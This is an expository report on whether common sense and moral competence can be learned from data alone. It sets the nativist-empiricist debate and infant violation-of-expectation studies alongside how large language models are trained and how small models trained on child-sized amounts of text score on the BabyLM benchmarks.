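# Can common sense and moral competence be learned from data alone?

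## What nativists and empiricists disagree about, and how infants are tested

Nativists and empiricists disagree about how much of what people know comes from experience. Nativists hold that the mind starts with some knowledge or some specialised ways of learning. Empiricists hold that general-purpose learning from experience is enough to produce that knowledge. Dupre's *Innateness and Language* traces the question back at least to Plato and the Chinese philosopher Mencius. In early modern Europe, Descartes and Leibniz held that knowledge of God or of mathematics is in some way independent of the senses, while Locke and Hume held that all knowledge comes from them. In the second half of the twentieth century, the dispute became an empirical one within linguistics and psychology, largely through the work of the linguist Noam Chomsky.

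Large AI models provide a new kind of evidence in this debate. Such a model starts with no knowledge of objects, minds or right and wrong, and acquires whatever knowledge it has from text, images or video. If it ends up with common sense, then at least one kind of learner can get it from data, though that may not tell us anything about children.

In this report, common sense has physical, social and moral parts. Physical common sense is a working understanding of how things behave, for example that a cup still exists inside a closed cupboard, that a ball does not roll through a wall, and that water keeps its volume when poured into a taller glass. Social common sense is an understanding of what people want, know and believe, and of what they leave unsaid because everyone takes it for granted. The moral part includes telling help from harm and a fair division from an unfair one. Moral competence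 requires both reaching the right verdict and responding to the features of the case that make it right.

### A scale of positions

Everyone in this dispute accepts that some of the mind's structure is innate. Even behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to explain conduct without mentioning inner states, granted a good deal of inborn structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, the leading behaviourist B. F. Skinner assumed that every animal has a natural repertoire of behaviour, such as a baby's sucking and babbling, which experience then shapes. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, whose account of language Dupre ranks among the most developed on the empiricist side, posits innate systems for recognising patterns, understanding other minds and collaborating, but denies that there is one dedicated to language.

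The positions therefore lie along a scale, as the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke described. At one end, encounters with objects entirely shape a child's understanding of them, and at the other, that understanding develops independently of any encounter. In *Nativism, Empiricism, and the Origins of Knowledge* (1998), Spelke judged the positions in between more plausible than either extreme.

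In *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, Margolis and Laurence (2024) distinguish nativist from empiricist theories by what they put in the "acquisition base", all the unlearned psychological structures from which concept learning begins. An empiricist base contains mostly sensory and motor representations plus learning mechanisms that work on any subject. A nativist base also includes abstract representations and mechanisms that each serve only one subject.

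"Innate" needs some care as well. On the definition Dupre adopts, a trait is innate to the extent that the learner's dealings with the environment do not explain its structure. It need not be there at birth. And three rather different things can be innate:

- *Architecture* is the fixed layout of the learner: which parts it has, how they connect, how much it can hold in memory.
- A *learning rule* governs how experience changes the learner, and an *objective* sets what those changes improve, for instance the accuracy of its predictions.
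- *Content* is information about the world, such as that one solid thing cannot pass through another.

Empiricists can accept an elaborate architecture and a powerful learning rule, as long as both work for any subject matter. They reject innate content about objects or minds. Some cases are hard to classify. A newly hatched chick learns from experience what its mother looks like, but its disposition to attach itself to some conspicuous object in its first days is a learning rule specialized for one purpose.

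Architecture, learning rule and content all contribute to a learner's *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes the learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. Every learner needs one, because any finite set of observations fits indefinitely many generalisations. Nativists and empiricists disagree about how specific the human bias is to particular subjects, and how much of it exists before experience.

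### The poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky's case for a specific bias rests on the claim that learners end up knowing more than their experience could have taught them, so that some of what they know must be innate. This is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. In Dupre's reconstruction, slightly simplified, it runs:

1. Children acquire a certain piece of grammatical knowledge.
2. Their evidence consists of the utterances they hear, perhaps together with the situations in which they hear them.
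3. They have a set of general-purpose learning mechanisms.
4. Those mechanisms, applied to that evidence, could not produce that knowledge.
5. Therefore something innate contributes to it.
6. This contribution is specific to language.
7. Therefore children have an innate endowment specific to language.

Chomsky's best-known example is the way English turns a statement such as "The man is tall" into the question "Is the man tall?" A child who hears only simple pairs like this could infer either that the first "is" moves to the front or that the "is" of the main clause does. For "The man who is tall is in the room", the first rule produces "Is the man who tall is in the room?", which no English speaker accepts, and the second produces "Is the man who is tall in the room?"

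A child can apply the faulty rule just by following the order of words, but the correct rule requires some grasp of how a sentence divides into parts. Chomsky asserted that a person might go through a considerable part of life without encountering a sentence that shows which rule is correct. On his account, children still never make the mistake that the word-order rule predicts. He explained this by proposing that they come to language already disposed to look for rules about structure.

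Critics have attacked every premise. The decisive sentences may be more common in what children hear than Chomsky supposed, general learning may be more powerful, or the preference for structure may serve tasks other than language, in which case the argument stops at step 5. The argument depends most on step 4, which is a claim about what general learning could not do with certain data. As Dupre notes, Chomsky was sketchy about both what children hear and what the rival learning mechanisms would be. Still, the argument succeeds if even one child masters one piece of grammar without adequate evidence, so the empiricist must have an answer for every piece of grammar and every child.

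### Core knowledge

Developmental psychologists later applied this style of argument to more than grammar. The most influential result is Spelke's theory of core knowledge, the proposal that infants start with a few systems for representing the world. *What Babies Know* (2022) lists six, which represent places, objects, number, geometrical form, agents and social beings. In Margolis and Laurence's summary, each system responds automatically to its own kind of input, works largely apart from the others and competes with them for attention. Many animals share these systems. Spelke thinks human children differ from other animals because they have language, which lets them combine ideas from separate systems into new concepts.

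Nativists also disagree with each other about how much is innate. Spelke argues that we have few innate concepts because a learner with many would face too many combinations to try out, a problem she calls "the curse of a compositional mind". Margolis and Laurence agree that concepts have an innate basis but doubt this argument for a small stock. They reply that a learner with only sensory concepts could also try wrong hypotheses forever, and that adults have vastly more concepts than infants yet can still learn. They think the starting state contains considerably more than Spelke proposes, including special-purpose biases of attention and memory.

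For objects, the theory consists of a few principles. *Solidity* means that solid objects do not pass through each other, *continuity* means that an object travels along a connected path, and *contact* means that objects do not act on each other at a distance. Core principles need not be fixed. *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents* (2025) found that both adults and children aged four to six could set such principles aside after seeing a small amount of counterevidence on a screen.

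### The drawbridge study

Infants cannot report what they believe, so for a long time psychologists inferred it from how they used their hands. The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that babies under about nine months do not lift a cloth to get a toy they have just seen hidden under it. He concluded that they lack *object permanence*, the understanding that an object continues to exist when out of sight. But a baby has to move the cloth and then grasp the toy, and one who cannot yet combine those actions would fail even if it knew the toy was still there.

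The violation-of-expectation method avoids the problem. Researchers infer what an infant expects from its greater surprise at impossible events, usually measured by how long it looks. The classic example is the experiment in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985). Researchers now apply the method to video models as well.

Twenty-one infants, on average five months and twelve days old, sat on a parent's lap in front of a small stage. On it a wooden screen swung back and forth through 180 degrees, in the manner of a drawbridge, with nothing behind it. The experimenters repeated this until the infant grew bored, which they defined as a fall in looking time of at least half over three consecutive trials. Psychologists call this phase *habituation*. Next they placed a yellow box behind the screen and let the infant see it there. Two test events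 then alternated:

- In the *possible* event the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it after 120 degrees and came back down.
- In the *impossible* event the screen rose, hid the box and carried on through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had gone. Then it swung back and revealed the box intact. A one-way mirror and a second, identical stage produced the illusion.

The parents wore glasses that blocked their view, and the observers who timed the infants' looking could not see the stage.

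The infants looked reliably longer at the impossible full swing on all three pairs of trials, even though they had already grown tired of that movement. An infant who forgot the box once it was hidden should have found the shorter, 120-degree swing more interesting, because it was new.

Infants might look longer at a full swing because it is more fun to watch. To check, Baillargeon and colleagues showed 22 other infants the same movements with the box to one side, out of the screen's path, so that neither movement was impossible. These infants had no overall preference, although those who saw the full swing first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials. The researchers concluded that five-month-olds know that a hidden box is still there and expect a solid screen to stop against it. *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) reported the same finding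 at four and a half months, and at three and a half months among infants who habituated quickly.

### Surprise or novelty?

The standard objection is that infants may look longer at an event because of how new or familiar it is, or because of some other perceptual feature, without any thought about what is possible. Infants tend to look longer at familiar things while they are still taking them in, and only later switch to new ones. In the drawbridge study, the impossible event also had the familiar movement, so infants may have looked longer at it for that reason.

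Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, put the problem in a small model. With the symbols shortened, let L be an infant's general level of looking, S the effect of a change in the screen's movement since habituation, B the effect of a change in whether a block is present, and P the effect of impossibility. Each effect counts as plus when the change or the impossibility is there and as minus when it is not. After habituation to the full swing without a block, the predictions are:

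possible event: L + S + B − P

impossible event: L − S + B + P

The lower line minus the upper line is 2P − 2S. Infants would look longer at the impossible event if P is positive, which is the original interpretation. They would also look longer if P is zero and S is negative, that is, if they know nothing about hidden blocks and prefer the movement they have seen before. The two test events of 1985 cannot distinguish between these explanations.

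To separate them, Bogartz and colleagues habituated three groups of twelve infants to three different events, then tested every infant on four. Novelty and familiarity accounted for the looking times, and adding P barely improved the fit. In the group that repeated the 1985 conditions, infants looked at the impossible event for an average of 13.9 seconds and the possible one for 18.7. This reversed the original result, though the difference was not statistically significant. A second experiment, with 52 infants, varied the number of familiarisation trials, and infants given fewer trials were more likely to prefer the familiar movement.

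This is a serious challenge, but the failed replication tested only twelve infants. The 1985 pattern did appear in the five who preferred the familiar movement. That preference was measured on the same test trials, however, so selecting infants by it produced much of the pattern.

Defenders of the method reply with controls. In *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) point out that infants who merely liked the familiar full swing should have liked it just as much when the box was out of the way, but they did not. Among the three-and-a-half-month-olds, the fast habituators looked longer at the impossible event, while the slow ones, who had presumably not finished taking in the movement, looked equally at both. If infants simply preferred the familiar, the slow habituators should have been the ones who looked longer at the impossible event.

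Other experiments do not use habituation. Infants of four and a half months looked longer when a hand released a box in midair and the box stayed up than when the hand released it on a platform. The difference disappeared if the hand kept hold of the box.

One control is to give infants an explanation for the surprising event. In a study of infants aged five and a half months, a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen with a high window but did not appear in the window. The infants looked longer at this than at a short rabbit doing the same. The difference disappeared when the experimenters first showed them two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen. The test events were the same, but the infants could now make sense of the tall rabbit's absence from the window.

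The best evidence on the method as a whole comes from Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*. They pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months, not including the drawbridge study. Within the same experiments, they measured how much longer infants looked at unexpected events and how much longer they looked at visually new ones. The effects were similar in size, at 0.29 and 0.24 standardised units respectively, but they varied with different factors. The response to unexpected events was smaller in older infants. The response to visual novelty depended on how thoroughly infants had habituated, but the response to unexpected events did not. These differences are hard to explain if a single preference for novelty produces both effects. The response to unexpected events also did not seem to depend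 on whether the expected event was the more visually novel of the two, as it was in the drawbridge study.

The effect is modest, however. One test for publication bias found signs of it and another did not, and correcting for it reduced the effect from 0.29 to 0.17 or 0.23. An experiment on twenty infants can easily miss or exaggerate an effect of that size. Other measures do not always show the effect. In *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025) measured the pupils of 21 infants aged nine to ten months, since pupils widen with surprise, and found no clear response across four kinds of violation. Paulus (2022) thinks infant psychology should abandon the method, while Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it as an important tool. The pooled data support keeping it, provided that researchers do not rely heavily on any single small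 study.

Even if the result were secure, the origin of the expectation would remain open, because a five-month-old has already had five months of looking at things. Spelke argued that handling objects cannot be the source, since infants represent hidden objects before they can reach or crawl, but that earlier visual experience and inborn growth both remain possible. Spelke and Baillargeon, who worked together on the drawbridge study, seem to have reached different conclusions. In 1998 Spelke listed Baillargeon among the researchers who appeared to favour the empiricist end of the scale.

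Researchers can control an animal's experience more strictly than an infant's. In one study that Spelke describes, chicks spent their first two days in a cage where the only object was a hanging triangle. Afterwards they treated a partly covered triangle, rather than its visible fragments alone, as the familiar object. They seemed to perceive the triangle as continuing behind the cover, though they had never seen one thing hide another. Human newborns fail a comparable test, and two-month-olds pass only if the display makes the object's motion easy to see. Young infants' poor eyesight may hide an ability they already have, or they may not have it yet.

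### How developers make a large model

Developers, by contrast, know what they put into a model. A large model is a neural network, a program that turns inputs into outputs using a great many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Developers choose the network's architecture, and for most language models they choose the transformer, a 2017 design that calculates how much each word should draw on each of the words before it. The weights start out random, so before training the model has no content in the sense above.

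*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text or other data. Software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, the *loss*:

loss = − [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2, given token 1) + log p(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) + …]

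The penalty is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Whatever the model has learned about grammar, geography or falling cups comes from reducing this penalty over trillions of tokens, though nothing in the formula refers to any of those subjects. A *multimodal model* takes in images or video as well as text.

*Post-training* is later training on chosen examples, human ratings or rewards, which shapes how the model behaves. Developers may train the model on example answers written by people, or have people compare its answers and then make the preferred kind more likely. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before it answers. It attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the results, and training makes the reasoning that led to good scores more likely.

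A model's pretraining text is data. Its architecture, loss and procedure for adjusting weights are not; they correspond to a learner's innate architecture, objective and learning rule. Post-training is a mixed case, because its examples, ratings and rewards reach the model through learning, and so count as experience, but people selected them to produce certain conduct. That makes them closer to schooling than to growing up among things and people. The claim that a model learned something from data alone is therefore strongest when pretraining was enough by itself. Even then, if the data are text, people who already had common sense wrote it.

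### Performance and competence

Chomsky distinguished linguistic *competence*, the mental representations that underlie speech, from *performance*, the speech itself, which also depends on other factors such as memory and attention. Applied to common sense, performance is giving the right output, and competence is giving it for the right reasons, so that it holds in new cases. Either can be present without the other. If the drawbridge study's conclusion is right, Piaget's infants had competence without performance, because they knew where the toy was but could not organise a search. The usual worry about models is the reverse, that they give correct answers for reasons that don't hold in new cases.

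Testers look for that in two main ways. One is *robustness*: the model should keep the right answer when wording, setting or irrelevant details change, and change it when relevant facts change. Suppose a model predicts that a marble will fall out when someone turns a cup upside down. It should predict the same for a bead in a mug, but not for a marble in a cup with a tight lid. If it still predicts that the marble will fall out of the lidded cup, it has probably matched a familiar story.

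The other is a check for *contamination*, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data. Unlike an infant, a language model may have been trained on the developmental literature. Textbooks have described the drawbridge experiment and its result for decades, so a model that correctly identifies which event surprises a five-month-old may only be reproducing the published answer.

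## Whether arguments about children carry over to machines

The infant studies and the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument concern human children and the evidence they get. A language model learns differently and from different evidence. Some people take a model's success to show that children need less innate knowledge than nativists suppose, while others hold that machines will need innate knowledge because children have it. Both inferences need further assumptions about how children and models differ as learners.

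### What a model's success proves

If a model starts without some kind of knowledge, X, and learns it from a body of text, that refutes the claim that no general-purpose learner could learn X from such data. It does not show that children learn X in that way. Knowledge that a child could have learned may still be innate, because a child born with it has a head start over one who must acquire it.

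In *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, Warstadt and Bowman (2022) recommend *ablation* as a way to reach a stronger conclusion. Ablation means removing one thing from a learner or its data and checking what it can still learn. In their toy example, experimenters would delete from the training text every sentence with clauses nested three deep, such as "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives". They would then test whether the model still prefers "lives" to "live". If it does, a learner can master subject-verb agreement in such sentences without encountering one. The result probably extends to children as long as the model has no other substantial advantage over them.

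A failure is harder to interpret. The model may have failed because it could not see, hear a tone of voice or talk with anyone. To show that children need whatever the experimenters removed, the experimenters would have to give the model every other advantage that children have, and nobody knows how to do that. Taking advantages away is much easier, so Warstadt and Bowman think such experiments are better suited to supporting empiricist claims than nativist ones.

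The condition covers innate advantages too, and those are hard to see. Nobody writes grammar into a transformer. But as Dupre points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models*, its designers made it for language, with a mechanism that links words standing far apart, and this might amount to a bias towards sentence structure. Warstadt and Bowman propose a way to measure such a bias. With the symbols slightly simplified:

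A(L) = the sum of P(e) over every e for which L(e) is in H

L is the learner, e is a course of experience it might have, and P(e) is the probability of that experience. L(e) is the rule the learner settles on afterwards, and H is the set of humanlike rules. The innate advantage A is the chance that the learner ends up with a humanlike rule. In Chomsky's example of English questions, suppose nine children in ten hear only simple questions, while one in ten also hears the decisive kind. A learner that picks the structural rule either way has an advantage of 1, while one that follows word order until it hears a decisive sentence has an advantage of 0.1. Dupre cites work by McCoy and colleagues (2020) in which several kinds of network showed no bias towards the structural rule.

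*Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) rejects the whole inference, arguing that models are evidence about humans only if both learn in the same way. That requirement is too strong for a possibility proof. Any general-purpose learner that does something refutes the claim that no general-purpose learner could do it, however that learner works. But Chomsky's argument needs only the more modest claim that *children's* general-purpose mechanisms could not learn language from what children hear. A model that works differently, or is trained on far more language, does not refute that claim.

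### A child's words and a model's tokens

Models do get far more language than children. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that a child hears at most about a million words a month, and about a tenth of that where people talk very little to or around the child. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports pretraining its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens.

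| Learner | Language taken in |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old, low estimate | 6 million words |
| Five-year-old, high estimate | 60 million words |
| Well-read 20-year-old, high estimate | 400 million words |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 500 billion tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4 | more than 32 trillion tokens |

DeepSeek-V4 was trained on between half a million and five million times as much language as a five-year-old has heard, counting each token as one word. A text has more tokens than words, but correcting for that makes little difference to a gap this large. Even at seven million words a year, a high estimate that Warstadt and Bowman cite, a child would need more than four million years to hear as much.

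Even a child who hears far less language than most can learn the rules of a new board game. Frank offers several explanations for how children learn from so little language, and they could all be true. Evolution may have given children core knowledge, or constraints that make it develop quickly. Children also see and touch what people are talking about, and much of what they hear comes from adults who simplify their speech and respond to the child. Simplified speech alone does not seem to explain this efficiency. In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) found that such speech has no unique value as training text. They concluded that children learn more efficiently than language models, rather than from better data.

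Researchers can also train models on about as many words as a child hears, but equal word counts do not make the comparison fair. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) point out in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* that most such models go through their text three to ten times, whereas a child hears each utterance once.

### The case for building knowledge in

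The psychologist Gary Marcus argues in the other direction, from children to machines. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats for representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a. Some a is unavoidable, since every learner needs an inductive bias. Marcus thinks that evidence from infants and animals shows much more innate machinery than this minimum, and that AI developers should therefore build more of it into their systems.

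Marcus's test case is a family of game-playing programs from the company DeepMind. One of them, AlphaGo Zero, became superhuman at the board game Go by playing against itself, and DeepMind described it as starting "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. Marcus lists what the programmers had built in: the rules, the layout of the board, a procedure for searching through moves and replies, network layers that recognise a pattern of stones wherever it lies, and a routine that uses the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected without affecting play. The chess version did not have this last routine, presumably because a person knew that chess lacks the same symmetry.

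An earlier DeepMind system had learned Atari video games from little more than the pixels, the score and the joystick moves. Marcus assumes, without an experiment to show it, that this system could not have mastered Go, and he infers that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to its extra innate structure. The example supports the view that built-in structure helps a machine. Even if Marcus is right, though, it does not show whether a machine needs the kind of structure that infants may have, because AlphaGo Zero's included the rules of Go, which no infant is born with.

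In *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, Luo, Li and Deng (2025) argue that children's hard skills rest on easy ones and so hold up when details change, while models lack this foundation of core knowledge. Multimodal models such as GPT-4o (2024) came close to human performance at understanding intentions, which children manage at six or seven at the earliest. Yet these models failed badly at working out how a scene looks from someone else's position, which children can do at three, and larger models did no better at it.

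They consider several reasons for this. Models may lack faculties that are wired into the human brain. Or they may have the knowledge but in a form they can't use. Countless passages and pictures illustrate that a thing stays the same when it looks different, but hardly any make this explicit, so the knowledge may be scattered across the network. The order of learning may also matter. A child starts with simple things and limited capacities, while a model is trained from the start on a mix of simple and complex material, such as nursery rhymes and tax law.

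Luo and colleagues find the argument from innate wiring inconclusive, because infants may acquire their early knowledge by fast learning, and a machine might learn what humans inherit. The other explanations are easier to test. If models have the knowledge but their answers don't show it, questioning them differently or inspecting the network should reveal it. If the order of training is the problem, starting with simple material should help. For grammar, Bazin and colleagues report that so far, sorting a child-sized amount of training text by difficulty has not consistently raised models' scores.

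As a remedy, Luo and colleagues propose more training data, with a physics simulator generating vast numbers of variations on experiments from developmental psychology. One is Piaget's three-mountain task, in which a child picks out the photograph that shows what a doll sees from the far side of a model landscape. Luo and colleagues see the problem much as nativists do, but their solution is empiricist. A model trained on thousands of toy landscapes may pass the three-mountain task and still be unable to take anyone's perspective elsewhere, so only quite different tests would show whether the training had worked.

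### More data, evolution and the bitter lesson

Empiricists about AI reply that poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments don't apply to a learner with plenty of data. This is a good answer to the claim that machines must have innate knowledge because children do, but it does not guarantee that more data will supply whatever is missing. In 2022 Warstadt and Bowman reported that models needed billions of words to do well on tests of physical and social common sense, and that models that passed still showed contradictory knowledge. More text helps only if it contains the needed information, and people seldom write down what everyone knows.

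A second reply is that evolution produced whatever innate knowledge humans have, starting from organisms that had none. Human intelligence can therefore arise without a designer who builds in an understanding of objects or minds. In *where the bitter lesson ends*, geohot (2024), a programmer who works on self-driving cars, uses this point against people who would hand-code only what human DNA contains. Evolution is itself a search, so geohot asks why anything should be hand-coded at all.

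Whether this helps empiricism depends on whether evolution counts as learning from data. In one respect it does. Animals that misjudged solid objects left fewer descendants, so over many generations genomes came to fit facts about the world that no genome contained at the start. But in that sense the lineage learned, not the individual animal. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* describes how little this resembles training a model. Evolution works on whole learning processes, and it takes a single step in the time that each one starts from scratch, runs for billions of steps and is deleted. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares the genome to the code that trains a model, and learning within a lifetime to the training, which puts the engineers who write the code in evolution's place.

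This second division fits what "innate" means in the dispute about children. An infant born knowing that objects are solid has not learned it, however its ancestors acquired that knowledge. So a nativist about infants can accept the whole evolutionary argument.

For machines, the argument shows that innate structure need not be hand-coded, but not that one training run can replace evolution. In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Trask estimates that repeating evolution could take more than 10^50 operations, against about 10^26 for training current models. The larger figure is a rough guess, but even if it were a trillion times too high, evolution would still take a trillion times as much computation as training a model. Trask adds that a model trained on human writing inherits some of what evolution and culture have already worked out, which would help explain why training takes so much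 less. If people do have innate knowledge, some of it has therefore probably reached the model through the text.

The philosopher Grimmer proposes an experiment to test the two views against each other. Standard training imposes empiricism "by engineering fiat", because developers start from a blank network and never try the alternative. Grimmer would have networks learn within simulated lifetimes while simulated selection adjusts what they are born with, favouring those that learn fast enough to survive childhood. The networks could then evolve to have a great deal of innate knowledge or very little.

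The third reply comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that researchers should stop putting their own knowledge into their systems and rely on search and learning, general methods that keep improving as computation grows. In a passage that Luo and colleagues quote, he warned against building in "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries", which is close to Spelke's list of core systems.

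Sutton's lesson is a generalisation from past projects about what works best as computation gets cheaper. It is good advice for a company that can buy more chips, but it tells us little about an infant, who has one brain and a few months of experience. Luo and colleagues also object that, unless we can explain why scale worked, its past success is a weak reason to expect it to remove every remaining obstacle. Nor does the lesson count against all innate structure. AlphaGo Zero's search procedure is an example of one of Sutton's two general methods, though its routine for turning the board is the sort of built-in symmetry he advises against. His evidence comes from projects in which people wrote knowledge in by hand, so the lesson would be consistent with knowledge put there by selection, as could happen in Grimmer's simulation.

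### How missing evidence can teach

A learner can draw conclusions from what never appears in its data, which arguments about how much data can teach often overlook. For example, suppose an adult teaches a learner the new word "wug" using a shelf of twenty toy animals, ten of them dogs. The adult picks out an example ten times, putting it back each time, and every example is a dog. The learner is considering two rules, that "wug" means dog and that it means animal. Both rules fit all ten examples, and nobody has said that the toy cat is not a wug.

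If the adult picks at random from among the wugs, each particular dog has a chance of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the broad one. The probabilities of the whole series are:

narrow rule: (1/10)^10

broad rule: (1/20)^10

The first is 2^10 times the second, so the examples favour the narrow rule by 1,024 to 1. This is the *size principle*. Among rules that fit the examples, the evidence favours the one that allows the fewest cases, more strongly with each new example. Inductive bias still matters. A learner who started out thinking the broad rule was 100 times more likely would end up favouring the narrow one by only about 10 to 1, and a learner who could not represent the narrow rule could never learn it.

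The calculation assumes that the adult draws each example independently and at random from all the things the word covers. Suppose instead the adult picks up whatever is at the front of the shelf, which happens to be dogs, and truthfully says whether each is a wug. Both rules predict a yes for every dog, so the ratio is 1 to 1. Infants seem sensitive to this difference. In a 2010 paper that Luo and colleagues cite, Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz reported that infants consider how someone drew a sample as well as what is in it.

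Training a language model involves the same arithmetic. Under the loss described earlier, a model that spreads its predictions evenly over twenty animals has a loss of log 20 on each example, and a model that keeps to the ten dogs has a loss of log 10. After ten examples the difference is 10 log 2, which is log 1,024. But text is not a random sample of events, because writers choose what is worth telling. They rarely describe pigs flying because pigs don't fly. They also rarely mention that cups continue to exist inside closed cupboards, because cups always do. A model that treated both omissions as evidence that something doesn't happen would wrongly conclude that the cups stop existing.

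### A world known only from text

The grounding objection goes further, holding that a text-only model has no contact with the world that text describes. A child learns "cup" while seeing, holding and dropping cups, whereas the model has only the words that tend to appear near that word. Part of the objection concerns whether "cup" refers to anything when a model produces it, which no test score will settle. The other part is that a learner confined to text cannot acquire common-sense knowledge, which researchers can test.

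The usual reply is that text reflects the world its writers live in, with its solid objects and other people. In stories, a dropped glass shatters more often than a dropped pillow, so a model can predict the next word better if it keeps track of what things are made of. Luo and colleagues suggest that models may even have an advantage over infants, who have no explicit symbols, because language gives models abstract concepts.

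Warstadt and Bowman assume that grounding can only help a learner. If they are right, a text-only model's success is more telling, because the model has a harder task than a child who can also see. Dupre is less sure, because extra information helps only a learner that can process it, it adds hypotheses to choose between, and children ignore some of what they perceive.

Developers can also train a model on images. In 2022 Warstadt and Bowman found hardly any evidence that pictures helped networks learn language, though most of the networks had learned from image captions, which are a poor substitute for conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more lifelike attempt by Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake (2024), who trained a network on the speech one child heard and video from a camera the child wore at times over about a year and a half. Training brought the network's internal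 code for a word closer to its code for what was in view when someone said it. Given a word and several new pictures, the network chose the right picture about as well as CLIP, a leading image model of the time that had trained on far more data. It did worse with toys, which vary widely in appearance, and nobody yet knows whether the method extends to the more abstract parts of language.

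## BabyLM: what a child-sized amount of text teaches

BabyLM is a yearly competition, started in 2023, in which researchers train language models on roughly as many words as a child hears. This removes one large difference between models and children, the amount of language they get. The organisers test the models on grammar and on simple facts about objects, places and people, so the results show how much of each a learner can learn from so few words.

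### The rules and the training text

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules of the latest round. The Strict track allows 100 million words of training text, and the Strict-Small track allows 10 million. At a million words a month, the high estimate given earlier, a child hears 10 million words in ten months and 100 million in a little over eight years. A model may go through its text several times, up to a total, counting repeats, of 100 million words in Strict-Small and a billion in Strict. The rules don't limit computing power.

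Entrants may choose their own text, though the organisers supply a collection. The 100-million-word version includes 28 million words of speech addressed to children, 26 million from children's stories, 22 million from film subtitles, 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia articles and 8 million from adult conversation. This only roughly matches what a young child hears, since toddlers don't take in millions of words from an encyclopedia. The encyclopedia articles should, if anything, help the models with facts about the world.

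### How the tests work

The grammar test, BLiMP (Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs), consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one element, only one of which is acceptable English. It covers 12 areas of grammar, according to *What Should Baby Models Read?* (2024). A pair of this kind would be:

- The keys to the cabinet are rusty.
- The keys to the cabinet is rusty.

A program multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to the successive tokens of each sentence, and the model passes if the acceptable sentence is more probable. The two sentences are identical up to the verb, which is "are" in the acceptable one and "is" in the other. If the model gives "are" a probability of 0.03 and "is" 0.02, and gives "rusty" the same probability after either, the acceptable sentence is one and a half times as probable and the model passes. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun,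 "cabinet", would fail. The method works with models too small to follow instructions, because it doesn't use any, but a model gets full credit for even a slight preference.

EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge) applies the same idea to common sense. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, wrote items with two contexts and two target sentences each. In one item a piano stands in front of Ali, who turns left in context 1 and right in context 2. Target 1 places the piano to Ali's right, and target 2 places it to Ali's left. The model earns half a point for each of these:

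P(target 1 | context 1) > P(target 1 | context 2)

P(target 2 | context 2) > P(target 2 | context 1)

Each comparison has the same target sentence on both sides, so a model can't raise its score by favoring more common sentences. Human raters scored 95%. Guessing gives 50% on both BLiMP and EWoK.

### Grammar is well ahead

In the 2025 round, some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP as a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion weights (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). EWoK scores in that round stayed within a few points of 50. The gap remained in 2026. The table's figures for 10 million words come from *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which recorded the leaderboard on 8 September. Those for 100 million come from *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu,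 Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026).

| Model (2026) | Words of text | BLiMP | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiushi Engine, highest overall score | 10 million | 68.3 | 49.8 |
| WWM curriculum | 10 million | 67.2 | 56.1 |
| RecGPT-10M | 10 million | 73.1 | 52.6 |
| GPT-2, the organisers' baseline | 100 million | 74.7 | 54.4 |
| Relational model, 18 layers | 100 million | 80.6 | 57.0 |
| Relational model, 16 wide layers | 100 million | 79.5 | 59.5 |

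The 59.5 in the last row was the highest EWoK score among the 55 entries in the Strict track. It is clearly better than guessing. EWoK has 880 item templates, so a model that guessed would usually score within about three points of 50. Several of the 10-million-word models scored in that range. Another test, GlobalPIQA, covers everyday physical actions and uses. Guessing on it yields 37.5, and ten leading 10-million-word entries scored between 36.1 and 40.7. The model with the best EWoK score got 36.2.

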